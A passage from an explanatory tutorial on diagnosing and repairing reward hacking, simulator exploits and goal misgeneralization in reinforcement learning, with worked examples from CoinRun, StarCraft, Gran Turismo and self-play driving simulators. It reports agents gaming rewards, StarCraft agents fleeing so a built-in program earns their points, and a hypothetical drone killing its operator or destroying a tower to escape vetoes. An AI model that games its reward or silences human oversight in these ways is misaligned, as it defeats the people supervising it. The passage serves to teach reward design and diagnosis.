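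*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition to this problem. A simulator is exploitable if, under the same reward, one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment. A team can test for this by running the intended and the unwanted behaviour in the simulator and then in a more trustworthy environment, such as a second simulator, a repaired version of the first or the real machine. If the unwanted behaviour scores higher only in the original simulator, the simulator is at fault.

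Suppose the cup robot scores 9 for carrying the cup in its gripper and 11 for balancing it on its wrist, which is faster. In a second simulator with realistic friction, carrying still scores 9, but balancing scores −20 because the cup falls. The reward ranks the two strategies correctly when friction is realistic, so the fault is in the first simulator. If balancing still scored higher with realistic friction, the team would have to examine the reward instead.

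The box surfing in the hide-and-seek experiment would fail this test. If the team has no second environment, it can look through recordings for events that should be impossible, such as an object gaining speed without a push.

The same paper proves that any ranking error caused by a faulty simulator could also have come from a faulty reward in a correct simulator. The behaviour and returns from a single simulator are therefore not enough to tell which of the two is wrong.

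### A goal that fits the training levels

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward in a correct simulator. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin.

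In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The levels differed in other ways, and the agent learned to get through them reliably. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the enemies and obstacles.

In training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" always led to the same actions and the same return. The reward therefore did not favour one over the other, and going right was probably easier to learn. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

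The return distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from reward hacking. An agent that hacks its reward gets a high return while misbehaving, whereas the CoinRun agent got a low return in the new levels, measured by the same reward that had trained it. It still moved through those levels skilfully, while an agent that simply could not cope with them would have died or got stuck.

The test is to separate features that always went together in training and see which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues first moved the coin, which showed that the agent was not looking for it but might still have been heading either for the wall or simply to the right. They then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, and it kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

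The network that predicted the value of each situation gave the highest values near the end wall, and a coin's presence made no noticeable difference. A team that looked only at these values would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

The number of successes should be compared with a baseline, because an agent may collect the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, and its agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for an agent that ignored the coin. The trained agent may have got it more often only because it was better at staying alive.

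If training on more varied levels changes the behaviour, that confirms the diagnosis. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A little variety helped less in a maze where a mouse had to find cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the mouse kept heading for that corner until the region was quite large.

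The unwanted goal can also be a useful step toward the intended one. In another maze, an agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

### A diagnostic procedure

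A team can combine these tests in the following order:

1. Measure the behaviour. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and count how often the behaviour appears. Count it also in the policy from before training, or in one that ignores the target, to get a baseline.

2. Note where it appears. If the agent behaves well in the training situations and badly only in new ones, go to step 5.

3. Score an example of the intended behaviour in the same simulator, with the same rewards and discount factor. If it has a higher return than the unwanted behaviour, the agent has learned too little. Training for longer, using an easier version of the task or starting the agent closer to the goal should then change what it does.

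4. If the unwanted behaviour has the higher return, score both behaviours again in a more trustworthy environment. If the order reverses, the simulator is at fault. If it stays the same, the reward favours the behaviour.

5. For behaviour that appears only in new situations, check whether the agent still acts skilfully. If it gets stuck or moves aimlessly, it has not learned enough to handle those situations. If it competently does the wrong thing, change one feature at a time, such as the position of the coin, to find out what it is pursuing.

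6. Change only the suspected cause and train again. If the behaviour remains, the diagnosis was wrong or there is a second cause.

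## Changing the training after an undesired strategy appears

A team that knows why an unwanted strategy appeared can change the reward, the environment, the situations the agent practises in or the policy that training starts from. Any of these changes can also affect behaviour that was already good.

| Change | When it fits | Cost | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the reward | The unwanted behaviour scores higher than the intended one | A new training run, whose returns the team cannot compare with the old ones | A new loophole |
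| Add a penalty | A program can reliably detect the unwanted action | Several runs to find the right size | The agent avoids useful actions too, or makes the same gain another way |
| Repair the environment | The behaviour works only because of a fault in the simulator | Programming work and a new training run | The repaired program has a different gap |
| Vary the training situations | The agent's habit fits only the situations it has practised in | More simulated experience | One skill gets worse as another improves |
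| Add demonstrations | The intended behaviour scores higher, but the agent never finds it | People or programs have to produce the examples | The agent copies faults in the examples |
| Retrain from an earlier version | The behaviour appeared late in training | Storing and testing many versions | The habit comes back, because its cause is still there |

For language models, the environment includes the program that grades the answers, so repairing it often means repairing the grader.

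Going back to an earlier version saves training time, but the team also has to make another repair. If the reward is still higher for using the worktop than the sink, the cup robot will start using the worktop again. The choice of version also matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a clear benefit from keeping the policy from the point in training where its own reward was highest, instead of the last one. With a flawed reward, however, the highest-scoring version may be the one that exploits the flaw most, so it is safer to choose using a separate measure of success.

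Demonstrations can show an agent a behaviour it has not found, but they do not make that behaviour score higher. Dharna and colleagues describe two agents for the board game Diplomacy whose training drew heavily on human play. Both still adopted strategies that experts considered unusually risky. In one game, an agent playing England gave up its entire homeland, then retook it and finished in a very strong position.

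Repairing the environment is harder if the simulator is a neural network, because there may be no single line of code to correct. In another of Dharna and colleagues' cases, an agent trained inside a network's imitation of the video game Doom learned to move in ways that made the monsters' fireballs disappear as they formed, which cannot happen in the real game.

### Two repairs in StarCraft

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit in one army, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. The designers rewarded the agents for reducing the enemies' health or shields.

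Some enemies have shields that regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to kill these enemies and instead let the shields recover, then damaged them again for more points.

Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and agents earn 1 reward point for each point of damage. Killing the enemy at once earns 150 reward points. If the agents destroy its shields and let them regrow four times before killing it, they earn 100 + 5 × 50 = 350.

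The team patched this exploit, though Dharna and colleagues do not describe how. One suitable fix would be to subtract a point from the reward for every shield point that regrows. The four recoveries would then remove 200 points, and the long fight would earn 150, the same as the short one.

*SMAClite* (2023), a lighter version of the benchmark, scales its reward so that destroying every enemy should earn at most 20 points. The paper notes that the total can still exceed 20 because health and shields regrow. A team can check for returns above 20, which mean that the agents have earned points for the same health or shields more than once.

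Dharna and colleagues report that after the patch, the agents broke the simulator. The agents' rewards were rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Recordings showed that they were leaving the area where the training program controlled them. StarCraft II's built-in program then took back control of the army, fought well and earned the points.

This time the team changed the environment and left the reward as it was. It rewrote the boundary rules so that the built-in program could no longer take over. Running away then stopped earning points, and the agents had to do the fighting themselves.

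A penalty for leaving the area would have been a weaker fix. If the built-in program earned 15 points per battle and the untrained agents earned 5, the penalty would have to exceed 10 points to keep them inside. It would also penalize agents that crossed the boundary by accident.

The order of events is uncertain. Jakob Foerster, the researcher who described the escape, places it in the team's first experiments, which used no shaping rewards. Either way, the team needed both fixes, because taking back points for regrown shields does not fix the boundary problem.

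### A thought experiment about a drone

At a London conference in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation that never took place, in which a drone killed its operator. Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* reports that the Air Force denied running one. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military.

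In the story, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid an attack. The drone killed the operator, who was keeping it from earning points. After its trainers added a penalty for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

The story included no numbers, but invented ones can show how the incentive works. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator approves six and forbids four. A "no" blocks the shot, and silence counts as permission. The system loses 5 points for the time it takes to reach the tower and 10 points for flying out of radio range.

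| Strategy | Points for sites only | With −100 for killing the operator | With +10 for each "no" obeyed as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Kill the operator, then destroy all ten sites | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the tower, then all ten sites | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Fly out of radio range, then destroy all ten sites | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The four forbidden sites are worth 40 points, and the drone can collect them by any method that stops the operator's orders. The penalty removes the incentive to use one method but leaves the 40 points available through the others. If the trainers also took away 100 points for destroying the tower, the drone would do best by flying out of range. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* makes the same point and suggests signal jamming as a possible next step.

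If obeying a "no" earns the drone 10 points, as much as destroying a site, it no longer gains by silencing the operator. With these numbers, the reward has to exceed 8.75 points per "no" for obedience to score higher than destroying the tower. However, if the drone can propose targets itself, it also earns 10 points for each proposal the operator rejects, so it gains by proposing sites that nobody would approve.

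Another fix is to award points only for destroying sites that the operator has approved. The drone would then earn 60 points by obeying, but if it destroyed the tower before any approval arrived, it would earn nothing and lose 5 points. It could still gain by making a harmless site look dangerous to the operator, much as the robot claw described earlier only appeared to hold its object. The designers could also change the firing rule so that the drone cannot shoot without a "yes" from the operator. Silencing the operator would then prevent the drone from attacking.

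An agent could learn the strategy in the story only if its simulator contained all of the following:

- an operator and a tower at particular places, which the drone's weapons can destroy;
- a communication link that stops working when either is gone;
- a rule that lets the drone fire when no order arrives;
- observations that let the agent find the operator or the tower again.

If the designers represent the operator only as a yes-or-no signal, no action by the drone can remove the operator. Even if the simulator includes all four parts, training cannot reinforce the strategy until an agent that starts with random actions happens to hit the operator or the tower and then destroys forbidden sites in the same episode. An agent built on a language model might try the strategy sooner, because it has already learned from text what operators and towers do, but the simulator would still need all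 four parts.

### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes a racing agent that Sony AI trained for the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. The agent had to win without driving unfairly.

The agent, GT Sophy, earned points for each metre of progress along the track. With this reward alone, it learned to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a collision by passing. The team therefore added points for gaining ground on nearby cars and took away the same number for losing ground, so the agent could not collect extra points by repeatedly falling back and passing again.

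The main penalties were these:

| Event | Size of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Grows with the time spent off it and the square of the speed |
| Touching a wall | Grows with the time in contact and the square of the speed |
| Any collision with a car | The same amount whoever caused it |
| Hitting a car from behind | Grows with the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | A further fixed amount, used on one track only |

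Before weighting, the penalty for leaving the track was the time spent off it multiplied by the square of the car's speed. Half a second off the track therefore counted as 5,000 at 100 kilometres per hour and 20,000 at 200. The agent also earned no points for progress while off the track, which reduced the gain from cutting corners. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars go much faster, squaring the speed would have made the penalty enormous, so the team used the speed itself and doubled the penalty in two difficult sections.

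Wurman and colleagues tested the off-track penalty by removing it on another track. The share of laps within the limits fell from 98 to 90 per cent, and lap times increased by about 0.6 seconds. The penalty had apparently helped the agent learn to drive fast as well as cleanly.

Collisions were harder to penalise. The game reported contact between cars but not who was to blame, which human judges, called stewards, decide from the context. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that the team at first penalised every collision, and the agent braked too much around opponents and gave way when they approached. In a demonstration with a very large penalty, the agent pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove on alone.

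The team next tried to penalise only collisions the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. Every set of rules had loopholes that let the agent hit other cars without a penalty. About a week before its first public races in July 2021, the agent was pushing expert test drivers out of the way, and the drivers warned that stewards would disqualify it.

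In that last week, the team returned to a small penalty for any collision and added larger ones for clearly bad collisions. The small penalty closed the loopholes because it applied no matter who was at fault. The larger ones discouraged the worst driving without making every close pass too risky.

A penalty for every collision had made the earlier agent timid, but by this time the agent could drive close to other cars more safely. A skilled driver can still be willing to race under a penalty that would keep a beginner parked, as in the earlier example.

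The choice of training opponents also affected how the agents drove. Agents that practised only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they met other opponents. Those that practised against aggressive cars learned to keep away from all other cars and were not competitive. The team got the best results by training agents against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents.

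Some skills required situations that rarely arose on their own. For example, the agent can use the reduced air resistance behind another car to pass it only when it is close behind on a long straight, which may not happen at all in a race. The team deliberately created such situations and varied the positions of the cars. The agent still gained and lost skills during training because some batches of data contained too few examples of one situation. Fixing each situation's share of every batch made the skills more stable.

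The human team won in July by 86 points to 70, and GT Sophy won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Between the two events, the researchers enlarged the network and changed the training, the opponents and some rewards, so the result does not measure the effect of the penalties alone. In separate tests, removing parts of the collision penalties made the agent more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged all of those versions much too unsporting.

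Each repair was expensive. Training one policy to race in traffic took 21 PlayStations between 7 and 12 days.

### Rewards that fit one algorithm

Wurman and colleagues tuned their reward by hand, as did all eight driving research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examines how such tuning affects a reward.

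The experiment used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it was not hungry. Each reward function assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

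One reward function gave the agent 0.1 points on each step when it was neither hungry nor thirsty, and took away 1 point on every other step. Over 2,000 episodes, agents trained with it went without hunger for about 94,300 steps at the lower discount factor and 12,600 at the higher one. Changing the learning algorithm could have a similar effect. With another reward function, one deep-learning algorithm averaged about 139,000 steps without hunger and another about 15,000.

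The researchers also gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. They could choose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts. Of these 22, 15 had already tried a reward that did much better with one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with a standard algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000.

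More than half of the 30 participants submitted a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts. One such reward gave the agent 0.5 points for each step it was hungry but not thirsty. This worked when the food and water were close together, but when they were in opposite corners, the agent could earn the most points by staying at the water and never eating. Most participants had judged how good each situation was by itself, without adding up what an agent could earn by staying in it.

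All these results come from one simple game, but StarCraft provides another example. *UneVEn* (2020) explains that the benchmark's designers had a particular algorithm, QMIX, in mind when they left out penalties for losing one's own units. QMIX could solve nearly all the battles without a penalty or with a small one. When the penalty for losing a unit equalled the reward for destroying an enemy, some battles became very hard for it. Someone who wants to protect the army would need that larger penalty, and might have to change the algorithm too.

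Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward. One describes the real task and stays fixed so that the team can compare results. The team trains with the other and can adjust it as freely as it would the discount factor.

### Why teams tune rewards anyway

Designers are often wrong about which change will help. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the researchers tested 30 ways to improve automated reward design, including many of their own ideas, and only four clearly helped. They then tried 24 combinations on four robot tasks. The two methods this short search produced ranked first and second overall, even when the comparison excluded every task used to develop them.

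*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* used the same approach for racing. Language models wrote rewards from text instructions, other models compared the resulting agents, and people gave feedback. This process produced agents that could compete with GT Sophy.

Trial and error also reveals facts that nobody can work out beforehand. GT Sophy's designers talked to stewards before writing their rules about blame, but learned of the loopholes only from the trained agents' behaviour.

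Tuning improves only what the team measures. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simulated robot that learned to scratch a patient's itch. Although it scored well on the task's standard reward, at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

### Retesting after every change

Continued training can change a policy even when the team leaves the training setup alone. Wurman and colleagues found that after GT Sophy had stopped improving overall, further training still made it slightly better at one skill and slightly worse at another. To choose a policy, they saved thousands and filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off the track. The remaining policies went through a series of skill tests, and people reviewed the results and videos. The best policies raced each other and then human test drivers, whose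 opinions counted in the choice.

Most teams can follow a smaller version of this procedure:

1. Make one change at a time and keep the old version. The two best methods in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* replaced a reward only when a new one beat it.

2. Before training, recalculate the returns of the intended behaviour, the old exploit and any other way to make the same gain. In the drone example, this would expose the tower before an agent found it.

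3. Judge old and new versions by the same measure of the real task, and keep that measure out of the tuning. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a check based on people's rankings can mislead if those rankings do not reflect what the people really want.

4. Repeat the tests for every earlier fault, including those that seem unrelated to the change. Do this after removing a rule as well as after adding one. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose episodes normally ended when its body dropped too low. When researchers removed that rule, it fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips.

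5. Include new situations, and don't choose only the ones that look difficult. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) found a reward that made a self-driving car crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest treating a reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the training situations, and having the agent act cautiously in others.

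6. Watch recordings even when the scores are rising, as they were when the StarCraft agents ran off the battlefield.

7. Train with several random seeds. Before using the reward with another algorithm or discount factor, test it again with that setting.

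## A worked example: training simulated cars to drive

A simulated driver has to make progress, avoid rare accidents, obey rules that a program can only partly check and share the road with others. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained one without showing it any human driving. Every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in their simulator, Gigaflow, used the same policy, which learned from the experience of them all.

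Gigaflow ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on variations of eight maps. Each road user started at a random place and had to reach a goal, often through one to three waypoints. The policy made a decision every 0.3 seconds. It observed its own speed, the nearby road and traffic lights and up to 20 other road users, but not where the others were heading. In under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics chips, the road users covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of driving. The whole run cost less than $8,000, at less than $5 per million kilometres.

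The finished policy beat the best earlier systems on three public driving benchmarks, even though each of those systems had been built for the benchmark it was tested on. One of the three, Waymax, starts from recorded traffic situations. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 of these situations, and the researchers judged five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

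In a separate long test, the policy drove an average of 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit anything or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for drivers in the United States, and one crash of any kind per 24,800 kilometres for a group of drivers in San Francisco.

The test was much easier than the training. Each world had 50 cars instead of up to 150, and all of them were driven by copies of the policy set to drive carefully. The researchers removed the random errors in the cars' movements, had the policy choose actions 15 times a second and made each car appear slightly larger to the others so that they kept more distance. The 3 million kilometres therefore measure how well careful copies of the policy drive around one another in a simulator, and cannot be compared with the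 human figures as a measure of safety on real roads.

Reaching such low rates also required extensive repairs to the simulator. As the policy improved, rare bugs came to cause most of the remaining incidents. Some cars "left the road" through gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes, created by rounding errors in the map files. The team repeatedly watched videos of the incidents, fixed the faults it found and trained again.

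### The attempt in Tartu

In August 2026, Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu reported an attempt to train drivers in the same way on a digital map of their city, where they hope to put the policy in a real car. They trained two neural networks of different designs, one on 630 years of simulated driving and the other on 57. Each network was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's.

Both did worse than Gigaflow. On Waymax they collided in 4.3 and 2.2 per cent of situations, compared with 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. Less training and smaller networks may explain much of the gap, but the team also traced some failures to the reward.

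The table compares the main parts of the two rewards. The speed v is in metres per second, and C is a weight that the program draws at random for each car.

| Event | Tartu | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | +0.25 | +1 |
| Collision | −C(1 + 0.1v) | −(C + 0.1v), with C from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | Penalty with a random weight | −0 to −3 |
| Crossing the stop line on red | Penalty | −0 to −1 |
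| Harsh acceleration, braking or steering | Penalty | Up to −0.1 per step for each limit exceeded |
| Position in the lane | Highest reward at the car's own preferred distance from the centre | Tiny penalty for distance from the car's preferred line |

### Checking the reward on paper

Take a car in the Tartu simulator with C = 1 and a trip with eight waypoints. If it arrives safely, it earns 8 × 0.25 = 2 points. If it crashes halfway at 10 metres per second, it has earned 1 point and loses 1 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 2, for a total of −1. A parked car gets 0. With a chance p of arriving, driving has an average return of

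2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

so driving beats parking once p is above one third. By the method of indifference points that Knox and colleagues used on older driving rewards, this reward makes it worthwhile to set off even if two trips in three end in a crash.

The sum omits the penalties for running red lights, leaving the road and driving harshly, and the points for lane position. It also ignores discounting and assumes that the crash ends the trip. If a car could reach more waypoints after the eighth, it would also lose the points for those by crashing, and the threshold would change.

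Lower values of C make the result more extreme. At C = 0.5, the penalty for a crash at this speed is 1 point, which cancels what the car has earned by the halfway point. A car that is certain to crash there therefore scores the same as a parked one. At C = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.2 points, so the car finishes 0.8 points ahead of a parked one. For parking to score better than driving at a crash risk of one in 1,000, C would have to be about 1,000.

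Gigaflow's reward is no stricter. Suppose a car with the highest collision weight, 3, makes a trip with three waypoints and a final goal. It earns 4 points for arriving, and a crash halfway at 10 metres per second leaves it with 2 − (3 + 1) = −2 points. The threshold is again one third, yet cars with this weight drove 3 million kilometres between incidents.

### Why the drivers can still become safe

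The threshold applies only to a car's current level of skill, which training improves. With C = 1, the average return rises with every crash the car learns to avoid:

| Trips without a crash | Average return |
|---|---|
| 33.3% | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.70 |
| 99% | 1.97 |
| 100% | 2.00 |

Where the car can drive carefully and still reach its waypoints, careful driving scores higher than crashing, even with a small penalty.

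However, going from 99 to 100 per cent adds only 0.03 points, and the policy needs an enormous number of trips to learn from such a small difference. Most of the driving in those trips is uneventful, so Gigaflow calculated the advantage of every action and discarded the roughly 80 per cent of steps where it was close to zero. This more than doubled the speed of training.

This argument also fails when caution takes more time. Gigaflow used a discount factor of 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a ten-second wait reduces the value of everything that follows by about 3.3 per cent. A car with 4 points still to earn would lose 0.13 points by waiting. If it pushes into a gap and crashes at 10 metres per second, it loses the 4 points and receives a penalty of 4. Pushing in therefore scores higher as long as the risk of a crash is below about 1.6 per cent, which is far more risk than a human passenger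 would accept.

The same impatience affects how the car behaves at red lights. It loses 0.13 points by waiting ten seconds and up to 1 point by running the light, so a car with a high red-light weight waits. At a light that stayed red for two minutes, it would lose about 1.3 points by waiting and would do better to drive through. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this by keeping every red light in training to ten seconds or less. They report that the policy also waited at the much longer lights it sometimes met in the benchmarks. It kept waiting as it had learned to in training, even though running those lights could have scored higher under the reward as written.

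### Random weights and reckless neighbours

The program draws new weights for every car at the start of an episode. Each car observes its own weights but not the others'. One network can therefore drive cautiously with one set of weights and recklessly with another. Every car also has to cope with neighbours whose driving style it cannot know in advance. After training, the team sets the weights to produce the driving style it wants.

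Gigaflow added some bad drivers. Up to 5 per cent of cars occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked hard for no reason. The program left their experience out of the training data, so the policy learned to deal with these drivers without learning to drive like them.

Sisask and colleagues checked whether the weights changed behaviour. Pairs in which both cars had a C below 0.1 made up 1 per cent of all pairs but 8 per cent of collisions. At least one car had a C that low in 49 per cent of collisions, compared with about 19 per cent expected by chance. The weight for leaving the road mattered only when it was very small. Raising it above 0.25 did not make cars any better at avoiding the edge, probably because they had little to gain by hitting it.

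### Red lights

The Tartu team tested its drivers on routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each offence, including 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. A car that finishes its route but runs two red lights and one stop sign scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 39.2.

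About 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the team examined, or roughly 18, were reward hacking. The training program penalised a car for crossing the stop line in its own lane. The policy had learned to move into the oncoming lane, pass beside the line and drive through the junction.

The next table shows the incentive using invented penalties of 1 point for crossing the line on red and 0.05 points for using the oncoming lane. The points lost by waiting come from the ten-second example above.

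| Behaviour | Penalty at the line only | Penalty for entering the junction on red |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for green | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Drive across the line | −1 | −1 |
| Go round the line in the oncoming lane | −0.05 | −1.05 |

Raising the penalty at the line would not help, because cars that take the detour never incur it. A higher penalty for using the oncoming lane might stop the detour, but it would also discourage cars from moving over to pass a parked van. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which removes the gain from the detour. The program should apply this penalty when the car enters the junction. Otherwise it would also punish a car that entered on green and was still clearing the junction when the light changed.

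The team can test the repair by putting a retrained car at a red light with the oncoming lane empty, where the detour is easiest. The team should also rerun the roughly 18 original situations and watch for new ways to bypass the light, such as cutting through a car park on the corner. It should count how many cars still drive off promptly on green, in case the new penalty has made them hesitate at junctions.

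Most of the other violations occurred because the training program, where the policy had learned to avoid running red lights, defined the offence differently from CARLA. Gigaflow's researchers similarly blamed 16 per cent of their policy's CARLA offences on imprecise checks for red lights and stop signs.

Here the team first has to decide which definition is closer to the traffic law, then use that one in training. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), a newer simulator built for the same kind of training, tracks the area that the car's body sweeps through as it moves. It records an offence if that area crosses the line while the light is red, so a car stopped at the line is not penalised for being there. A fall in violations that comes only from a changed definition does not make the driving safer, so before training again a team can run the recorded violations through both its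 old check and its new one. A person then needs to watch the video of any case on which the two disagree.

### Stop signs and pedestrians

The tests also recorded 117 stop-sign violations. The Tartu reward contained nothing for stopping at a sign, so a car that stopped lost time without gaining points.

Sisask and colleagues then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one encounter. The cars had learned to negotiate with each other, apparently without relying on the stop lines.

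Wu and colleagues require a car to stay below a set speed for a certain time before it may cross the line. This rule is easy to program and would make the Tartu cars halt. But a car could halt and then pull out in front of someone. Sisask and colleagues say they have not yet found a general way to detect in code whether a car has given way.

The program could check whether the side-road car gave way by simulating the encounter twice, once with that car and once without it. If the car on the main road arrives noticeably later when the side-road car is present, the side-road car did not give way. This would double the computation for each encounter, but the program would need to do it only near stop lines.

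The 63 encounters are a good test of any repair. After retraining, the side-road car should give way in nearly all of them, and hiding the lines should change what it does. The team should add encounters with no other traffic, where the car must still stop, and some in which the main-road car never gives way.

The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently, again because the reward had no term for letting them cross. It stopped for pedestrians waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of cases, and drove past in front of those already walking across in 15 per cent. The researchers propose a penalty for passing a waiting pedestrian. A test of this penalty should include people who stand near a crossing without wanting to cross, to check that the car does not wait for them indefinitely.

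Some failures needed no change to the reward. In Waymax, 20 per cent of the 56 failures the team examined happened because another vehicle appeared directly in front of the car or inside it. In CARLA, cars sometimes hit lamp posts that the team had left out of the cars' observations because the simulator gave only a large box around each post that covered part of the lane.

### A loophole in the driving test

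CARLA's scoring formula also had a loophole. Suppose a car runs one red light in every fifth of its route. Its score is 14 after the first fifth, 19.6 after the second and 20.6 after the third, then falls to 19.2 after the fourth and 16.8 at the destination. The car would get its highest score by stopping after 60 per cent of the route.

CARLA reports that entrants were deliberately ending their routes early to raise their scores. In March 2025 it replaced the repeated multiplication in its scoring with a linear formula, so that stopping early would no longer help. A benchmark's scoring formula acts as a reward function for the people who enter it, and a team that compares its policy with others on a benchmark has to check that formula as carefully as its own reward function.

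### Drivers trained on copies of themselves

The encounters at stop lines worked because both cars ran the same policy. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait. Sisask and colleagues say one cause of their policies' failures was relying too much on others to cooperate.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues measured this reliance in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026). They trained drivers by self-play with fixed reward weights and counted the collisions that were the driver's own fault. A driver caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among cars that followed simple rules for keeping their distance. The gap did not close over 100 billion steps of training, and a more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, widened it.

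The researchers consider Gigaflow's random weights an effective remedy, but one that requires a huge amount of training. Their own remedy, which needs less training, gives control to a hand-written planner and switches to the trained policy only when every option the planner evaluates would fail. On 1,000 difficult situations with rule-following traffic, this combination scored 57 out of 100, compared with 45 for the trained policy alone and 24 for the planner alone.

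The problem does not appear in every study. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested its self-play drivers among replayed human traffic and among drivers from separate training runs, and their improvement persisted in both. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single car among scripted and recorded traffic, and found that the two did about equally well. Good results do not seem to depend on using copies as traffic, although copies are an easy way to supply it.

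Wu and colleagues combined the two approaches. Their simulator mixes copies of the policy with rule-following cars, parked vehicles, roadworks, crash scenes and pedestrians who step out in the middle of a block. Their policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded city traffic, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. nuPlan is a weak test of the difference, because a planner that mostly follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92.1, and the scoring ignores red lights. A policy with the same red-light habit as the Tartu team's could therefore score well.

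All the drivers described so far receive exact lists of nearby objects, which a real car does not have. Sisask and colleagues intend to add hidden objects and detection errors to their training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a policy on simulated camera images instead. Because images make every step take more computation, it replaces reinforcement learning with a method called DAgger, in which the policy being trained (the student) drives and a teacher supplies the right action for each situation the student gets into.

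### Half an hour of human driving

Many driving habits are arbitrary. If every car in a simulator drove on the left, or gave way to cars from side roads, traffic would flow just as well, so a reward for arriving safely would not favour the human custom. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) use recordings of human driving, instead of extra reward terms, to teach simulated cars these customs.

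They first train a small network to imitate human drivers. They then freeze it and train a new policy by self-play, with +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. During this training, the program also penalises the policy for differing from the imitator:

penalty = λ × sum over all actions of q × ln(q / p)

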